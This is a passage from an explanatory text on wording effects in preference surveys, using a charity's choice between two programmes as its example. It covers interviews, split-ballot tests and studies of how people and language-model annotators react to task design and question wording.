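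Evaluators can now compare two definite changes, as in swing weighting. However, they still have to guess how serious the fever is and how long the higher incomes last, and the draft gives only one side of Programme A's outcome. In the third draft, the researcher therefore adds that the fever is severe, lasts a week and leaves no lasting harm, and that both programmes run for one year. The researcher also adds that with Programme A, 600 fewer children would fall ill and 400 still would.

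Next she replaces "more important", which could mean more urgent, more beneficial or more suitable for a charity. In the fourth draft, she asks, "In your own judgment, which programme would do more good for the people of the district?" The new wording specifies what evaluators should judge and whose standard they should apply. She also explains that the charity will use the answers to choose between the programmes, because people who have to guess the purpose may guess differently.

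The last change is meant to produce the exchange rate the charity needs. A choice between these two programmes shows only which one people rank higher, so the researcher gives each evaluator a random number of families for Programme B (100, 300, 1,000 or 2,000) and sees how the choices change. Asking people how many families it would have to reach would also produce a rate, but they might start from the 300 in the description and adjust too little. If her results suggest that opinion would divide evenly at about 600 families, then the typical evaluator considers preventing one week of fever roughly as good as giving one family an extra $200 for a year. This rate may not hold for much larger programmes or richer families.

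### Asking people how they read the question

A carefully written question can still mislead people in ways its writer did not expect. In a cognitive interview, a respondent answers the draft question and explains how she understood it, often while thinking aloud. The interviewer might ask her to repeat the question in her own words, what she counted as "good", and whether she believed the programmes would work.

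Respondents need to believe a scenario because they may silently change one they find implausible. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina discuss this problem in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). If a survey promises that a safety programme will succeed completely, respondents are likely to discount the promise. If it gives an implausible cost, they tend to substitute the cost they expect. An economist who takes the answers at face value may think people's preferences are irrational when they have only answered a different question.

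In the charity's interviews, one person might include the money that parents spend on medicine while another ignores it. The researcher could write that the illness costs families nothing, but few people would believe her, so she gives a realistic figure instead. Someone else might ask how Programme B raises incomes. After these changes, the version for 300 families reads:

> A charity will use the answers to this survey to choose between two programmes. It can fund only one, for one year.
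>
> In one district, 1,000 of the 5,000 children have a severe fever for a week each year. All of them recover fully. Each illness costs the family about $10 in medicine and lost pay.
>
> Programme A would vaccinate children against the fever. 600 fewer children would fall ill, and 400 still would. Family incomes would otherwise stay the same.
>
> Programme B would give $200 to each of 300 families who now live on $1,000 a year. 1,000 children would still fall ill.
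>
> In your own judgment, which programme would do more good for the people of the district?
>
> Programme A / Programme B / They are equally good / I can't decide / I don't think they can be compared

The last two answers separate people without a view from people who reject the comparison. The interviewer should also ask whether people trust vaccines, because someone who distrusts them is judging the method as well as the benefit.

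Johnston and colleagues suggest a rough minimum of four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more for unfamiliar subjects. Groups are an efficient way to discuss language and find out what information people need. But members influence one another, so individual interviews are better for sensitive topics and for exploring in depth how one person interprets the questions. A researcher can combine the two by having people complete the draft survey alone before they discuss it as a group. The participants should come from the population she wants to study, because students in a class may not have trouble with the same questions as other people.

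A few interviews will catch common misreadings but can easily miss rare ones. If 30% of people misread a word, and anyone who misreads it reveals this when interviewed, eight interviews have a 94% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.7⁸). If only 10% misread it, the chance falls to 57%, and even 20 interviews would miss the problem about one time in eight. Interviews also won't reveal most framing effects. Someone who reads about children falling ill may understand every word and not realize that she would have answered differently if she had read about children staying well.

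### Giving different versions to different people

A split-ballot test can reveal influences that respondents do not notice. The researcher randomly assigns each respondent one version of the question and compares the groups' answers. In the charity's survey, a random half of respondents could read about Programme B first, and a random half could read how many children would stay well instead of how many would fall ill.

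The groups need to be fairly large. Suppose people rate a programme from 0 to 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 175 people per version. For a difference of three points, she needs about 700 per version. With only 100 per version, a measured difference of one point has a 95% interval from −4.5 to 6.5, which is too wide to rule out an effect of wording.

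In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a large test of this kind on the layout and order of questions. They recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets as offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, all with the same definitions and tweets. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

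| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

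Annotators used each label least when both appeared on one screen. In that version they ticked whatever applied, so a missing tick could mean that they had rejected the label or had not considered it. In the last two versions, annotators used each label less often when it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of annotations in that round.

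The size of an order effect can differ a lot between studies. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they judged it first and 39.3% when they judged it after offensive language, a gap of 7.3 points. The corresponding gap in the second and third rows of the table is only 1.4 points. A researcher therefore can't take a correction from one study and apply it to her own question.

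Kern and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on the labels from each version, and the classifiers made different predictions about new tweets. But a classifier predicted labels from its own version no better than one trained on another version did, so a developer could not have found the best layout by comparing how accurately each classifier predicted its own version's labels.

A split-ballot test can show that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not which version is right. Johnston and colleagues point out that a value can change with a survey's information or framing and still be valid, since market behaviour varies in similar ways. If two versions give different results, the researcher should interview people again to find out whether she accidentally asked two different questions.

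### Averaging over wordings

If the versions do measure the same target, the researcher can reduce the effect of wording by averaging over several of them. More answers to a single wording won't help much. Suppose that the effects of equally acceptable wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points and individual answers to any one wording have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the overall average is then

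√(6² / number of wordings + 20² / number of answers)

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 answers to one wording | √(36 + 1) = 6.1 |
| 4,000 answers to one wording | √(36 + 0.1) = 6.0 |
| 100 answers to each of four wordings | √(9 + 1) = 3.2 |
| 25 answers to each of 16 wordings | √(2.25 + 1) = 1.8 |

A researcher who collects 400 answers to one wording would usually report a standard error of 1, because her data contain no information about other wordings. The true standard error, which includes variation between wordings, is 6.1. Ten times as many respondents would reduce it only to 6.0, while splitting the original 400 among four wordings would nearly halve it.

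This calculation assumes that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the wordings she might have used. If every version makes Programme A sound five points better than it should, the average will also be five points too high. The typical total error is then √(37 + 25) = 7.9 with one wording and √(10 + 25) = 5.9 with four, so using four reduces it by only a quarter instead of nearly half. Because four near-copies of one sentence would probably share most of their bias, the researcher should vary the features that are most likely to matter, such as the order of the programmes and whether the description starts with children who fall ill or children who stay well.

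Four wordings also give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters. If their averages have a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 22, assuming a normal distribution. She should publish each version's result next to the average, and leave out any version that interviews have shown to be defective.

### Repeating some items

Repeating a question helps separate random error from real differences between people. If the same people rate a programme twice and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 14, the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 14/√2, or about 10. If the ratings across people have a standard deviation of 20, random error accounts for about a quarter of the variance (100 out of 400).

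The researcher should put other questions between the two ratings, because people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. Asking twice would expose an evaluator like the one who rated the same chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100, but not someone who misreads "good" the same way both times or is swayed equally by the wording each time.

A researcher can learn more by asking everyone twice, repeating the same wording for half the respondents and changing it for the rest. Suppose the differences between each person's two answers have a standard deviation of 14 in the first group and 20 in the second. Random error accounts for a variance of 196 (14²), and the change of wording adds about 204 more, for a total of 400 (20²). This comparison can detect wording effects that raise some people's answers and lower others', which a comparison of averages would miss. It could have shown how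 much of the inconsistency in the AI-harm ratings was random.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

When someone's answers conflict, the researcher can show her both and ask whether she wants to change either. In the charity's survey, an evaluator might choose Programme A over Programme B when B reaches 1,000 families, but choose B when it reaches only 300.

People often change their answers when shown that they are inconsistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained preference reversals to 11 players who had made them, and nine changed an answer. The people Baron's team asked to reconcile their health judgments seldom objected. But these demonstrations cannot show whether people corrected a mistake or gave in to someone who plainly expected them to be consistent. A careful interviewer would say that both answers may be right, avoid suggesting which one to change, and keep the originals.

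Training people before they answer is an alternative. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013) describes a three-stage procedure for this and presents it as a first step towards putting the 1999 building code into practice. Decision makers first practise thinking about preferences in numbers, using values that the analyst supplies for an unrelated task. They then apply the method to a familiar decision of their own, and finally to the problem at hand. Two managers of oyster habitats went through these stages, and their weights appeared free of the prominence effect, in which people put too much weight on the most important feature. With two people, this shows that the procedure is feasible but not that it works in general.

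Such remedies have had mixed results. IDinsight tried giving people explanations and time to think in Kenya and India in 2025, but this did not make their preferences more consistent. Training evaluators to follow a rule can make their answers uniform, but they may be applying a rule they don't accept.

### Does reflection clarify values or change them?

Wright and Kriewall (1980) found some evidence that reflection clarifies values. They surveyed high school students about colleges a year before the students applied. Some students first received a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Utilities estimated from these students' answers predicted their applications better than the other students' utilities predicted theirs. The applications were real decisions made much later, so this is stronger evidence than consistency within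 a single survey.

In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) describe that study and also test a much lighter form of preparation. They asked 68 students to choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. Some students first read a list of features that backpacks can have, such as different materials and thicknesses of padding. Pictures on the page showed either dollar bills, to draw attention to price, or clouds, to draw attention to comfort. Among students who had not read the list, 46.7% of those who saw dollar bills chose the cheaper backpack, compared with 11.1% of those who saw clouds. Among students who had read it, only 7.1% of those who saw dollar bills chose the cheaper backpack, and they were no more likely to do so than those who saw clouds.

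Carlson and Bond's explanation is that people form likes and dislikes as they read the list, before the pictures can influence them. The list may also have made comfort seem more important to everyone, because its description of comfort mentioned stitches that chafe and padding that stops the bag's contents from jabbing the wearer. The groups were also small, with about 17 students each. But similar lists reduced two other context effects in further experiments, and results were similar in a fourth study where people wrote their own lists. The researchers' descriptions are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

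Thinking can also push people away from their earlier views. Carlson and Bond cite research in which merely thinking about something made attitudes towards it more extreme, and other work in which people who had begun to favour one option interpreted new information as supporting it. Group discussion adds the influence of other members and reduces the amount of independent evidence. If 100 people deliberate in groups of ten, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.2, their average is only as precise as one from about 36 people who answered independently (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

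A researcher can test for both possibilities. Suppose 70% of people choose Programme A under one wording and 40% under another. If the figures after reflection are 57% and 54%, reflection has removed most of the wording effect. If they remain at 70% and 40%, it has removed none of it, however confident people have become. But the two groups could also converge because of a new influence. For example, a discussion leader who favours health programmes could move both to 80%. The researcher should therefore also randomly assign people to different leaders and different background material, to check whether these now influence the answers in place of the wording.

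Reflection is most useful when the charity wants people's considered judgment and can show that the result does not depend on the process. If it wants to know what the wider public thinks now, the answers people gave before the discussion are better evidence, because most people will never take part in one.

### Replacing people with language models

Language models don't get tired, and developers can use them to judge thousands of items cheaply. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether they are less sensitive than people to how a task is set up. They had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment, using 12 designs. The designs varied whether a model gave the two labels together or separately (and in which order), whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it stated its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet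 three times in each design.

The models were consistent when the design stayed the same and less so when it changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 with the majority of the human annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. A developer who only repeated one design would have missed most of this variation.

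Reiter and colleagues also compared these effects with those in the human data. The figures below are standard deviations of the share of tweets that received each label, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People, five versions | 331 | 270 |
| Models, all 12 designs | 560 | 572 |
| Models, six designs without confidence scores | 463 | 513 |

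The last row is the fairer comparison, because the human annotators did not state their confidence. There, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. But the human and model versions were not identical. Each human figure also averages over about 180 people, so individual reactions to a layout can cancel out, which can't happen with a single model. Averaging over several models would probably narrow the gap.

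If sampling were the only source of error, the estimated share of offensive tweets would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Including differences between runs, designs and models raises the margin to 12.8 points. The variance is then 76.7 times as large, so the 3,000 tweets give about as much precision as 39 tweets would with sampling error alone.

Tests on people did not predict how models would react. Putting both labels in one task lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Models also differed from one another when shown six tweets at once, with three assigning more hate-speech labels and four assigning fewer.

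Asking the models for confidence scores did not solve the problem either. It changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. On average, stated confidence was close to how often a model gave the same label under another design, but it was a much poorer match for how often the model agreed with human annotators.

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the definitions constant. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. They gave 14 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to exactly one question in each pair. The pairs concerned truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a chatbot's answer gave usable help towards a prohibited goal.

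Every model sometimes contradicted itself. The most consistent, GPT-5-mini, did so in 5.7% of cases on average, and the smallest Llama model did so in 66.3%, more often than if it had answered at random. Models that were consistent on one task were not always consistent on another. For example, a mid-sized Qwen model contradicted itself in 4.3% of the grammar pairs and 70.9% of the toxicity pairs. Llama models leaned slightly towards answering yes, and OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards no.

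Hwang and colleagues did not give the same pairs to people, so their results do not show that models are worse than people. Some of the contradictions may also come from random variation between runs, which the researchers could turn off only in some models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones were generally more consistent, so newer models may do better. Even so, a developer who uses a model as a judge should ask it both questions and send contradictory cases to a person.

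Replacing people with models therefore does not remove wording effects, but it makes them easier to measure, because a developer can run every item through a dozen designs and report the range. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs for each model, and more when the result depends on an absolute figure. Comparisons between groups or years are safer if the design stays fixed, provided the design affects each group equally.

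When the goal is to measure what people value, a model's answer is only a prediction of what people would say. A developer can check that prediction against a random sample of human judgments, but those judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Models can't replace a well-tested human survey, but they can extend it to more items.

### Publishing the exact wording

Other researchers can check a study for wording effects only if they know the questions its evaluators were asked. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don’t You Agree?*, examined 51 studies in which people judged computer-written text and found that only eight reported their questions. A reader of the other 43 could not tell whether the researchers had asked a leading question such as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" or a neutral one such as "How do sentence A and sentence B compare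 in terms of fluency?"

Instructions and examples can also affect evaluators' judgments. A researcher who has spent months with her own system's output may choose examples of good writing that resemble it, and evaluators may then use those examples as a standard. Evaluators may also try to please her. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people were more likely to prefer a device if they knew the interviewer had developed it, even when it was worse. The paper's own examples are hypothetical, so they show how wording could favour a system but not how often it has.

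In AI training, the missing details can affect what a system is allowed to say. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect and combine people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because those judgments determine which outputs a system may produce. After a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that developers currently disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate such systems properly. They are especially concerned about how developers select raters and tell them in advance what counts as good behaviour.

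Publishing the wording lets others repeat the question, test a different version and judge whether two studies measured the same thing, although it does not correct the wording's effect. The charity should publish every version of its question, including the instructions and the order of the programmes, with the number of people who saw each version and their answers. It should also report who the evaluators were, how it recruited and paid them, how many questions each one answered and whom it excluded. Johnston and colleagues add that researchers should keep the scripts from their interviews and record what they changed as a result. If language models supplied any of the answers, readers also need the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the date.
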